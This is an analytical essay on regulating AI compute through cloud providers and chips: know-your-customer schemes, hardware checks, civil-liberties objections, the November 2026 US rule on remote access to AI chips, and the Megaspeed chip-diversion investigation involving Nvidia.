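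The size of an inference workload is also a poor guide to its danger. Training a leading model keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, while inference divides easily into small jobs that can run separately. A provider can use the amount of compute to estimate how many copies of a model are running and how fast, but producing a few dangerous answers takes very little compute. Egan and Heim left inference out of their scheme, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the research literature still has no comprehensive plan for governing it.

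The boundary between training and inference is becoming less clear. Developers commonly improve a trained model through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and the developer adjusts its weights according to how good they were. Much of this training is therefore inference. A finished model that spends a lot of compute on each answer may also occupy a large cluster for a long time, as training does. A classifier that distinguishes the two well under the training methods of 2026 may need replacing when the methods change.

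### When a job is split among providers

If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and a developer divides a job of 1.2 × 10²⁶ equally among six providers, each provider sees a customer at 20 per cent of the threshold, well below the first warning. Even with perfect records, all six could miss that the job exceeds the threshold, because none of them can add up the total. Banks call the problem *structuring*: breaking up a large payment so that no part of it triggers a report, which is a crime under American law.

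A developer that moves from one provider to the next may be easier to notice, because it has to use a great deal of compute at each one. A customer that rents 40,000 chips for two weeks and then leaves, for example, would at least attract attention. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of use as well as the total.

Heim and colleagues doubt that splitting the work among providers would be practical for the most advanced models. Each new generation has tended to need about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold is slightly above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep its use of each one below the threshold, and few companies can supply so many chips. The work would also slow down if distant data centres had to exchange results constantly. This is a good argument for models far above the threshold, but a model only slightly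 above it would need just two providers.

The obvious remedy is for providers to compare records, but competition law may restrict this because rivals would learn who was buying compute and how much. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing their other customers. The method works only if a customer appears under the same identity on both lists, so it depends on the KYC check. Providers must also be able to recognise partial training jobs, or they will include harmless work in the total.

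### Building the checks into the chip

Chips could carry out some of these checks themselves. Under one proposal, a chip would prove roughly where it is. A trusted computer would send it a message, and the chip would reply with a digital signature that no other chip could produce. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres. This could reveal that somebody had moved a chip to a forbidden country, but not what it was being used for there.

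A chip could also report how much work it had done. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters that would count clock cycles or another sign of activity, and whose reports the recipient could trace to the genuine hardware. The most forceful proposal is a digital licence that the regulator would have to keep renewing.

Parts of this technology exist, but the complete systems are less advanced. The H100 already has a protected area that can confirm some facts about a job without revealing the code or data, and every recent Nvidia chip provides the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used. However, Rahman and Tajdari wrote in 2026 that researchers were still establishing whether location checks are feasible, and their own results for dishonest owners depend on protective hardware that they did not build. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*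 describes one of the most ambitious designs, which would let a chip prove that it had not performed certain operations, as being at an early stage.

These mechanisms would take some decisions away from the cloud provider, much as the nuclear services replaced a custodian with a code. A provider that earns $30 million from a forbidden customer may be tempted to get rid of the records or delay the shutdown. If the chip sends a signed report directly to the authority, the provider cannot alter it. If the licence expires, the chip stops, however much the customer is paying.

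The provider would still have the chips in its building and could try to tamper with them. The authority would also depend on the manufacturer to design the checks honestly and protect the secret keys. Chips already sold without the checks would keep working for years. General Nichols's objection would also apply in a new form, because a failure in the licensing system could stop a hospital's computers along with those of a banned developer.

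### The civil-liberties objection

Most of these proposals avoid looking inside a customer's files, but an authority that wanted to know a model's purpose would be tempted to demand access to them. Lu argues that such a demand would probably violate the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, by subjecting the customer to an unreasonable search, and its First Amendment, by forcing the provider to speak.

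The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so a private company can generally search its customers' files without breaching it, unless the company is acting on the government's behalf. Courts have considered this exception mostly in cases about images of child abuse. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court held that Google was not acting for the government when it scanned for such images, because the law required it to report what it found but did not require it to search. Cloud providers do not appear to inspect the models their customers train. Lu thinks that if a new law made them start, they would struggle to show they were doing it for their own business reasons.

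The customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu compares encrypted data to papers in a locked briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which has never stopped the police from reading a letter they lawfully hold. Lu replies that, unlike a language, which anybody can learn, a good encryption key can't be guessed. She also points to more recent Supreme Court decisions that strongly protected the contents of mobile phones and records of their past locations. The court has not decided whether encrypting data in the cloud is enough to create a reasonable expectation of privacy.

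The government can answer the customer's objection in two ways. The first is that people lose protection for information they voluntarily give to a third party. In *Smith v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court applied this rule to the numbers a person dials, which the telephone company records for its own purposes, but distinguished them from the contents of the call. By analogy, the number of chips a customer rents would have little protection, while encrypted training data would remain protected. The second is that customers consent to searches when they accept the provider's terms of service. Courts disagree about whether accepting such terms counts as consent, and the terms of the three largest providers promise customers control over their data without mentioning that the provider might search it for the police.

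If an automatic classifier flags a training job, officials may need a warrant to open the customer's files when no employee of the provider has looked at them. In the cases about child abuse images, two federal appeals courts held that officials who opened files without a warrant in similar circumstances had gone beyond the company's own search, and two others disagreed. The flag alone might still justify questioning the customer or applying for a warrant.

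Lu's First Amendment argument distinguishes facts from judgements. The government can usually require a business to disclose plain facts, such as the date and size of a training run. A rule requiring providers to report models capable of malicious use would make them give an opinion, so a court might examine it more strictly. American officials proposed a rule with this requirement in 2024.

Lu's larger concern is that a provider could be ordered to write software that breaks its own encryption. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple write software to get past the security of a gunman's phone, but the FBI found another way in before the courts settled the matter. Lu argues that code can be a form of speech, and that providers express a commitment to privacy through their encryption, so an order to undermine it would force them to contradict their own promises. Such an order would also be far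 broader than the danger required, because it would open every customer's data when few customers train large models. A determined customer could also add its own encryption.

For American customers, the Fourth Amendment argument seems stronger than the free speech argument. It draws on a long series of cases about searches, while the decisions that treated encryption code as speech involved academics who wanted to publish it. Some scholars maintain that code which merely makes a machine work is not speech. But the Fourth Amendment would probably help foreign customers abroad less, because American courts have given them much weaker protection. Many of the proposed rules are about foreign customers, so the provider's own right to refuse may matter more.

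Foreign companies may stop using American providers if they expect the US government to read their data, so the objection does not depend entirely on American law. They have some reason for concern. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used its foreign surveillance powers to order access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Every customer that leaves also takes its usage records out of the authority's reach.

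### Whether metadata is enough

Heim and colleagues reply that effective oversight can mostly rely on *metadata*, such as names, payments, chip counts, hours, power use and network traffic, without access to a job's code or data. They would monitor the few companies able to train leading models most closely, which reduces the danger to ordinary people's privacy. Lu largely accepts this. She expects courts to uphold a duty for providers to report usage and payment records, since they already collect them for their own business.

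Confidential computing could provide some of the information that metadata lacks. For example, the protected part of a chip might certify that a developer had run a required safety test and send the authority only the result, so the provider would not need to see the model. Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that these methods still needed full testing in commercial use. The methods also depend on the customer's participation, so they work better for a developer that wants to prove compliance than for one that is hiding something.

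Lu recognises that this restraint has a drawback, because the facts that are easiest to measure may be poor indicators of danger. A small model trained on biological data could be more harmful than a huge one that translates novels, but metadata would draw attention to the larger model. An authority could ask the customer for more information or seek a warrant, but it would first need a reason to be suspicious.

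Very detailed metadata may also reveal the contents it is supposed to protect. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical signals from chips exposed the structure and weights of AI models. A court might well treat a probe that takes ten million readings a second differently from a monthly electricity bill. Rahman and Tajdari used once-a-second readings, which probably reveal much less, yet their classifier was at least as accurate in the two studies' basic tests.

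## The rules that reach AI compute through its owners

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but for years it did not clearly restrict renting them out. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, first advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not an export. BIS repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS gave this advice before developers trained large AI models in rented data centres.

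A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy the best chips could therefore rent them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of these chips, ranking well above what the size of their economies would suggest. Smugglers probably took some of the chips on to China, but they had less reason to while Chinese companies could apparently use the chips lawfully in those countries.

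### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks. Security Magazine links the proposal to a concern that developers in China could still train large models remotely, despite somewhat effective controls on chip exports. The department planned to use its powers over technology supply chains, so it did not have to decide whether renting out a chip was an export.

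The proposal resembled Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme, but it would have required identity checks on foreign customers of every size and none on American customers. It mainly required providers to report information, so a provider that reported a training run could usually have kept serving the customer. The department does not appear to have issued a final version. In January 2025 the new administration revoked the executive order that had called for the training reports.

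A few days earlier, the Biden administration had published a much broader plan, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists the main exceptions. Companies in 18 allied countries and territories could receive chips without a licence, and companies in many other countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. Large data-centre companies could apply for a single authorisation to build around the world if they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced unpublished models.

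After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In November 2026 it formally rescinded most of the rule, including the control on model weights. The United States gave up this direct control over AI models but kept its controls over the chips that train and run them.

Congress has considered changing the law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access and Security Act* (2025), sponsored by the New York Republican Michael Lawler, would add "remote access" to that list. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that BIS could then require licences for remote access and penalise violations. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. WilmerHale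 confirmed on 18 November that the bill had not become law, and it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS announced a rule on remote access on 15 November 2026. It took effect on 19 November as an *interim final rule*, meaning that it applies while the public can still comment on it, in this case until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which BIS must now enforce. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. WilmerHale takes the wording of BIS's statement as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

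The central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, is an *end-use control*, so the need for a licence depends on how the chips will be used, not on which country they go to. A seller needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the seller knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo. The 22 include Russia, Iran and China, which here includes Hong Kong.

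The headquarters test also applies to the ultimate parent of the company that signs the contract, so a firm in Singapore is covered if its ultimate parent is in Shanghai. A Chinese parent could try to avoid the test by selling part of the firm, so the rule also requires data centres to check for direct or indirect ownership and control. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets this as a broad test, because someone can control a company without owning most of it.

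The threshold applies to the total capacity that a data centre provides to all of these companies, so four Chinese firms that each rent 200 H100s would jointly exceed it. *Linked data centres*, which share resources and workloads as a single system, count as one even if they are connected only digitally. An owner therefore cannot avoid the rule by dividing one service among several buildings.

A customer can still structure its rentals by splitting them among unconnected owners. A Chinese firm could rent 700 H100s from each of ten providers, and each provider would stay under the threshold. If the firm joined the chips into one system, the data centres might count as linked, but the rule does not require the providers to compare records.

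A seller's "knowledge" includes awareness that a forbidden use is highly probable, so the seller cannot ignore strong signs that its chips will serve Chinese companies. BIS expects the seller to obtain evidence of the data centre's KYC checks, including checks on who owns the data centre's customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows the use is forbidden, unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale. This gives a chip manufacturer a reason to find out about the developer that will use its chips.

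The rule also covers indirect access. A data centre may rent chips to a French company that trains models for a Chinese one or supplies models to it. According to Holland & Knight, a seller that has reason to know this needs a licence if the threshold is met. A provider can use company registers to find out who owns the French company, but not who buys its models.

The end-use licence is unnecessary if the data centre provides the chips only for *commercial recommender systems*, which rank or suggest products and content to users, and the seller files a report with BIS. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. The exemption lets Chinese shopping sites and social networks keep running their recommender systems, but providers find it hard to verify that customers use the chips for nothing else. A customer could rent 5,000 chips for a shopping site and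 use some of them at night to train a language model. A classifier that detects training would not be enough to identify this misuse, because recommender systems need training too.

BIS reviews applications for the end-use licence case by case, and no general exceptions apply. It can also require a licence for specified shipments by writing to the company. BIS can therefore approve a Chinese company's access on conditions, but applicants cannot be sure which conditions it will accept.

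Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to the restricted companies before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that those without a licence by then will "face future export restrictions". An owner that applies in good time may still miss the deadline if BIS takes too long to decide. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not specify which prohibition such a licence would lift.

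### Which countries face extra licensing

Under a separate provision, section 742.6, exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips' intended use. BIS imposed this requirement because it considers these countries likely places for smugglers to divert chips to forbidden users. It will decide licence applications case by case, partly according to how effective the country's export controls are and how well its officials work with BIS. The five governments therefore have a reason to supervise their data centres more closely.

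Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt from this country requirement, provided the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. According to National Law Review, the report must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS will therefore learn from these reports how many new chips American companies install in these countries, but not how the chips are used.

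Summaries of the November rule disagree about whether its licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates is new. Holland & Knight describe it as new, with an exception for certain approved companies. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) traces it to a rule of July 2026. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), the July rule moved the country into a more favourable export group and let named parties receive advanced chips without a licence. The November rule kept a licence requirement for other recipients there, with a presumption that BIS will approve their applications. The newly added countries are therefore the other five. Other countries in certain export-control groups already needed licences.

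### A Malaysian data centre

The TPP of an H100 is 15,832, a little less than the rounded figure of 15,840 used earlier. The number of H100s that reaches the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96,

so a data centre exceeds it with 758. National Law Review makes the same calculation for newer chips.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
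| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of leading AI developers. At the efficiency assumed for the 90-day job in the previous section, it would need about twelve years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The threshold is also less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one recipient import each year without a licence.

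The threshold does not depend on how long the chips are rented. As the rule is worded, renting 1,000 H100s for a day exceeds it, while renting 700 for a year does not, though the second customer could do about 250 times as much computation. But because the rule counts access to chips, it covers both inference and training, and the provider does not have to tell them apart.

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre with 4,000 H100s, which it installed in 2025. It rents 500 of them to a firm in Singapore whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, and has no other customer that the rule covers. The firm has access to

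500 × 15,832 = 7,916,000 TPP,

which is below the threshold. The Malaysian company needs no end-use licence. It also doesn't need a country licence for renting these chips, because they are already installed and are not changing hands.

The firm then asks for another 500 chips, which would raise its access to 15,832,000 TPP, above the threshold. BIS treats the change to a restricted use as a *transfer (in-country)*, even though the chips don't move. The Malaysian company must therefore obtain a licence before it provides the extra capacity, even if another company imported the chips and sold them on. If the full 1,000 chips had already been in use before 19 November 2026, the company would have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

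A 2023 rule would matter if the data centre were smaller. BIS now interprets it as requiring a licence to supply chips to a data centre if a restricted company uses more than half of the centre's total computing power. The firm's first 500 chips are 12.5 per cent of the 4,000 at the data centre, but they would be 56 per cent if it had only 900. On BIS's reading, the supplier would then have needed a licence to ship the chips there for the firm, even though 500 H100s fall below the new threshold.

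If the owner has to buy the chips first, the country requirement also applies. The table assumes that the Chinese-owned firm uses less than half of the data centre and that its work does not qualify for the recommender exemption.

| Owner and source of chips | Firm rents 500 H100s | Firm rents 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian owner, chips already installed | No licence | End-use licence |
| Malaysian owner, new chips | Country licence | Country and end-use licences |
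| US owner, new chips | No licence, but monthly reports | End-use licence and monthly reports |

An American owner in Malaysia therefore has an advantage when it buys chips, but not when it rents a large number of them to a Chinese company. WilmerHale points out that the end-use control has no exception for data centres that American companies run.

### How the rule reaches foreign owners

The US government can stop a company with no American business from getting more American chips, though it may struggle to collect a fine from that company and has no inspectors in most Malaysian data centres. Most AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, but American rules apply to them because their makers use American technology. The rules still apply after somebody installs the chips in a foreign-made server.

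In routine cases, the seller provides the pressure, because it cannot safely ship the Malaysian company's next order if the company refuses to disclose its customers. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that in more serious cases the government could temporarily bar exports to a foreign company or put it on the Entity List, which restricts what it may receive from American suppliers. The Commerce Department also plans to monitor countries that tolerate evasion and to consider restricting imports from them.

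This punishment can exceed any fine that a small company could pay. Suppose a data-centre company would lose $30 million by turning away a Chinese customer, but $200 million if it could not buy more American chips. By the earlier formula, it should turn the customer away if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 15 per cent.

The threat is much weaker against an owner that already has all the chips it needs than against one that plans to expand every year. A company with enough chips could keep using them to serve its Chinese customers for several years, especially if it planned to close or to buy other countries' chips later. The rule would still forbid this, but the most useful American punishment would come too late to change the company's conduct.

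BIS also uses this method inside China. It may approve sales of certain less powerful AI chips there, under conditions set by a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026). These include requirements that the Chinese recipient run "rigorous" KYC checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and that an independent laboratory check the chips before they leave the United States. The laboratory is easier to supervise because it does its work before export, while the American government will find it hard to tell how a data centre in China has screened its users.

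Even a friendly government may find the rule costly. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore first responded by saying it was studying the details. Garekar thought the rule might end South-east Asia's data-centre boom. A country that has given land and electricity to data centres stands to lose if foreign customers leave, but it has no say in BIS's licensing decisions.

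### Whether existing law allows the rule

The government presents the rule as a control on chips rather than cloud services. American export law already treats a change in who uses an item in a foreign country, or how they use it, as a kind of transfer. On this view, BIS can require a licence when an owner starts using its chips for a restricted customer, just as it could if the owner sold the chips to that customer. The rule's drafters called it a "logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

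WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 Act permits all of this. The rule seems to regulate a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies, and BIS had long advised that its regulations did not cover such a service. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the new power. That support is awkward for the government but not conclusive, since agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have.

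The government's case seems stronger for new sales than for chips already abroad. BIS clearly has the power to control exports, and asking what a buyer will do with a chip is an ordinary part of that. It is less obvious that a data centre transfers a chip when a different customer logs in. A court would have to decide whether the new customer changes the chip's use or user in the sense Congress meant, or whether the owner is simply continuing to rent out computing power.

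The second dispute is over whether past sales broke the rules. In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips went elsewhere. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) reports that BIS reaffirmed this headquarters test in May 2026. In the November rule, BIS goes further and claims that "for an entity" always included sales to a data centre whose main remote user was such a company. It defines a main user as one with more than half of the computing power, and it urges companies that violated the requirement to report themselves.

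Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about earlier data centres "contestable", and National Law Review is openly incredulous that a prohibition few people had noticed could have existed since 2023. The 2023 wording did not expressly mention renting. In 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited cloud services to China. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, BIS advised in May 2026 that genuine data-centre operators need not stop using chips they already had, as long as their activities otherwise complied with the regulations.

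The government has a partial answer to each point. The old cloud advice was about whether renting out a chip is an export, while the dispute over "for an entity" is about whether somebody shipped the chip on a Chinese company's behalf. The assurance of May 2026 covered only operators that otherwise complied. If a supplier in 2024 filled a Malaysian data centre with chips that one Chinese company had ordered and would use alone, it is natural to say that the supplier exported the chips for that company. But a supplier whose buyer had many customers, one of which used 51 per cent of the capacity, had little reason to expect BIS to set the threshold at half.

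The claim puts companies in a difficult position even if no court ever accepts it. A supplier that reports itself admits breaking a rule it may not have broken. If it stays silent and BIS later wins the argument, it may face a heavier penalty and lose the credit for coming forward. Some suppliers will probably avoid all Chinese-owned customers, even those below both thresholds.

### What the rule leaves alone

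The rule restricts companies because of their nationality, whatever they are building, and it does not restrict domestic AI developers. An American company can rent or build a data centre with 100,000 chips and train any model without a licence under this rule. A British company can do the same at a data centre in Britain if it is not working for a restricted customer. A Chinese bank can use 800 H100s in Norway to detect fraud only if the data centre's owner has a licence.

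National Law Review also notes that the rule's wording does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips there have not been exported. A Chinese company could apparently rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without the licence that the owner would need to rent them out in Malaysia. The rule therefore restricts where Chinese companies can rent American chips more clearly than whether they can rent them at all. The US government might prefer that they rent in the United States, where it has much more power over the owner and could investigate the customer under other laws.

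The European Union has no close equivalent. Its AI Act puts duties mainly on the companies that develop, sell and use AI, and does not require a company that only rents out computing power to find out who is training a model. European cybersecurity law does require cloud providers to manage security risks and report serious incidents, which overlaps with the "securer" role that Heim and colleagues propose. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to make it easier for customers to switch to a competitor. This protects customers from being trapped, but it also gives any single provider less power to restrain a developer.

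Malaysia plans to collect more information from the owners. Its trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Comparing the two figures could reveal that a company had imported thousands of chips but used too little electricity to run them, which would suggest that somebody had moved them elsewhere. It would not identify the customers using the remaining chips.

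## How the owners of AI compute have behaved

Until November 2026, companies that rented out American AI chips abroad mostly decided for themselves how closely to examine Chinese customers. Journalists found most of the known cases, usually through published or leaked documents, so the cases include many exposed failures and announced refusals. When a provider quietly serves or turns away a suspicious customer, it goes unreported, so nobody can calculate from the known cases how often owners cooperate.

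### Two customers that no rule barred

In August 2024 Reuters reported on more than 50 tender documents that Chinese institutions had posted in public databases. At least 11 institutions had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. One was Shenzhen University, which had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon Web Services account that gave it access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. US rules kept Nvidia from selling these chips to the university but did not stop Amazon from renting them out. Amazon said it complied with all applicable US laws.

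The university had bought the account through a Chinese intermediary, and the tender did not specify the project. It is unclear whether Amazon knew who the final user was. The sum was also tiny. At an assumed price of $5 per chip-hour, $28,000 would rent eight chips for about 29 days. A know-your-customer scheme for very large training runs would not have covered this account.

INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, reportedly arranged to rent Nvidia's Blackwell chips and use them from China. According to a Wall Street Journal report of November 2025, the server maker Aivres sold 32 racks, holding 2,304 of the chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. INF Tech said that it did no military research.

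Indosat must have known who its customer was, and the arrangement was apparently lawful. Under the November rule, the seller would need a licence for such a deal, because the chips in the racks are rated at about 36,000 TPP each, almost seven times the threshold. But in 2025 no authority had asked Indosat to refuse, so the case is poor evidence that owners disobey. It does show that a Chinese developer could find an owner outside the United States with thousands of the best chips.

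### Megaspeed's rise and the first inquiries

Megaspeed International, a Singaporean cloud provider, bought Nvidia chips and rented out computing power to companies including China's Alibaba. Megaspeed depended on Nvidia to make the chips.

Financial Express' *What is Megaspeed?* relays the New York Times' account of the company's origins. A Chinese gaming business took the name Megaspeed in March 2023, under the executive Alice Huang. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, became its owner that November, and Nvidia made it an official cloud partner four days later. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, bought more than $4.8 billion worth of AI processors and servers between June 2024 and February 2026.

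International Business Times' *How Megaspeed Allegedly Moved Nvidia Chips Through Singapore and Malaysia* reports that nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips sat in Malaysian and Indonesian data centres that appeared to serve customers in China remotely, which was legal under the rules of the time. Separately, American officials suspect Megaspeed of helping chips reach China. Sending them there through front companies could be a crime, but Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

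According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after detecting suspicious activity through its monitoring. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Also in June, American agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over what became a criminal inquiry.

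Singapore had started its own investigation in February 2025 into whether Megaspeed and other companies had made false declarations about servers. According to Financial Express' *Megaspeed breaks silence on Alice Huang*, Singapore learned of the American interest only on 24 June, the day of the joint inspection. Two friendly governments had been investigating the same company for about four months, apparently without sharing information.

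### Whether the no-sell listing worked

Nvidia acted within about a month of the request for its records. This timing fits the earlier penalty model, in which an owner enforces a rule when it thinks discovery is likely. But Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the joint statement does not give Nvidia's reasons, so Nvidia may have acted on something it found itself.

The listing may not have cut off the supply. Reuters reviewed internal Megaspeed records with 110 entries from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion in total, although this includes deposits, loans and overlapping deals. The Standard's *Megaspeed's $13 billion in AI computing deals* reports that one entry is an $804 million order from Speedmatrix to Aivres in July 2025, the month after the listing. The order was for 249 modules of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At about $3.2 million each, the modules were probably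 full racks of 72 chips, or nearly 18,000 chips altogether. Reuters could not establish which orders suppliers had filled or who used all the equipment.

Chris McGuire, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, says that Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025. According to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on a partisan American site, he also asked whether the listing covered subsidiaries such as Speedmatrix. The orders to Aivres suggest another possible gap, since Nvidia could refuse Megaspeed's own orders and still supply a server maker that sold to Megaspeed, unless it also restricted the server maker.

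The records also suggest that Alibaba wanted the chips. Its Singaporean subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, appears repeatedly as a customer, with one refundable deposit of $2.12 billion. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips, and an agreement with Apex covers 2,248 computing modules. The matching numbers make it likely, but don't prove, that Speedmatrix bought these servers for Alibaba to use. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* adds that the documents do not show hardware reaching China.

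### The dispute over Commerce's inquiry

The New York Times reported on 9 November 2026 that the Commerce Department had halted its Megaspeed investigation in 2025 after Nvidia's lawyer contacted the investigators (Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*). According to RedState, the agents had declined a meeting, and the lawyer, Tim Teter, told them that Jeff Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had led him to believe that Nvidia could speak to them. The Justice Department later asked the agents to pause their work.

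Commerce officials deny that the senior official told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered in the case, according to the Taiwanese report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026). A supplier with relevant sales records has ordinary reasons to talk to investigators, so the contact alone does not show that Nvidia tried to end the inquiry. But few companies subject to the export rules could get such a senior official to listen to them.

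Nvidia's no-sell list was also a private measure. Commerce left Megaspeed off the government's equivalent, the Entity List, for another 17 months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed listed for months, but that the decision belonged to Commerce. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports that President Trump suggested the Commerce Secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, Nvidia acted against Megaspeed before Commerce was willing to.

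### Resignation, listing and subpoenas

Singapore police concluded in February 2026 that they lacked the evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed offences over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They warned her and barred her from returning. The inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people continued. Singapore complained that it had received little American help getting information about Supermicro, a US server maker. Supermicro says Megaspeed was never its customer.

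The case became a scandal in November, when news organisations reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, and that American officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies this. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the US Attorney General said investigators had reached no conclusion about whether she was a spy. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November.

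Malaysia announced its own investigation the next day. The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026) reports that Speedmatrix did not need a permit to import chips, but that anyone exporting advanced American AI chips has needed one since July 2025. Officials were therefore trying to find out whether any of the imported chips had since left the country. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that any of the hardware had left Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed hired an American law firm to make an inventory of its chips. A complete count could do much to settle whether chips had been smuggled, but it would not show who had used them remotely.

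The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies, including Speedmatrix and Apex, to the Entity List on 23 November (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything covered by the US export regulations, and Commerce will refuse applications by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the government cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that diversion had occurred. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips.

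On the same day, Nvidia announced that its board had unanimously reinstated Jensen Huang. It said senior government officials had given their views and that the board was confident he posed no security risk. Trump had personally lobbied the board to bring him back, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*. Nvidia also formed a board committee on export controls and began looking for a chief compliance officer. Independent directors continued to investigate whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang.

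Prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia for information about Megaspeed and the suspected diversion of Supermicro products. They regard Nvidia as a witness, and people familiar with the matter say it has complied. RedState's *Nvidia, Employees Subpoenaed in DOJ Probes Into Illegal AI Chip Exports* (2026), citing CNN, reports that officials expect to charge individuals tied to Megaspeed, but The Straits Times cautions that such investigations can end without charges.

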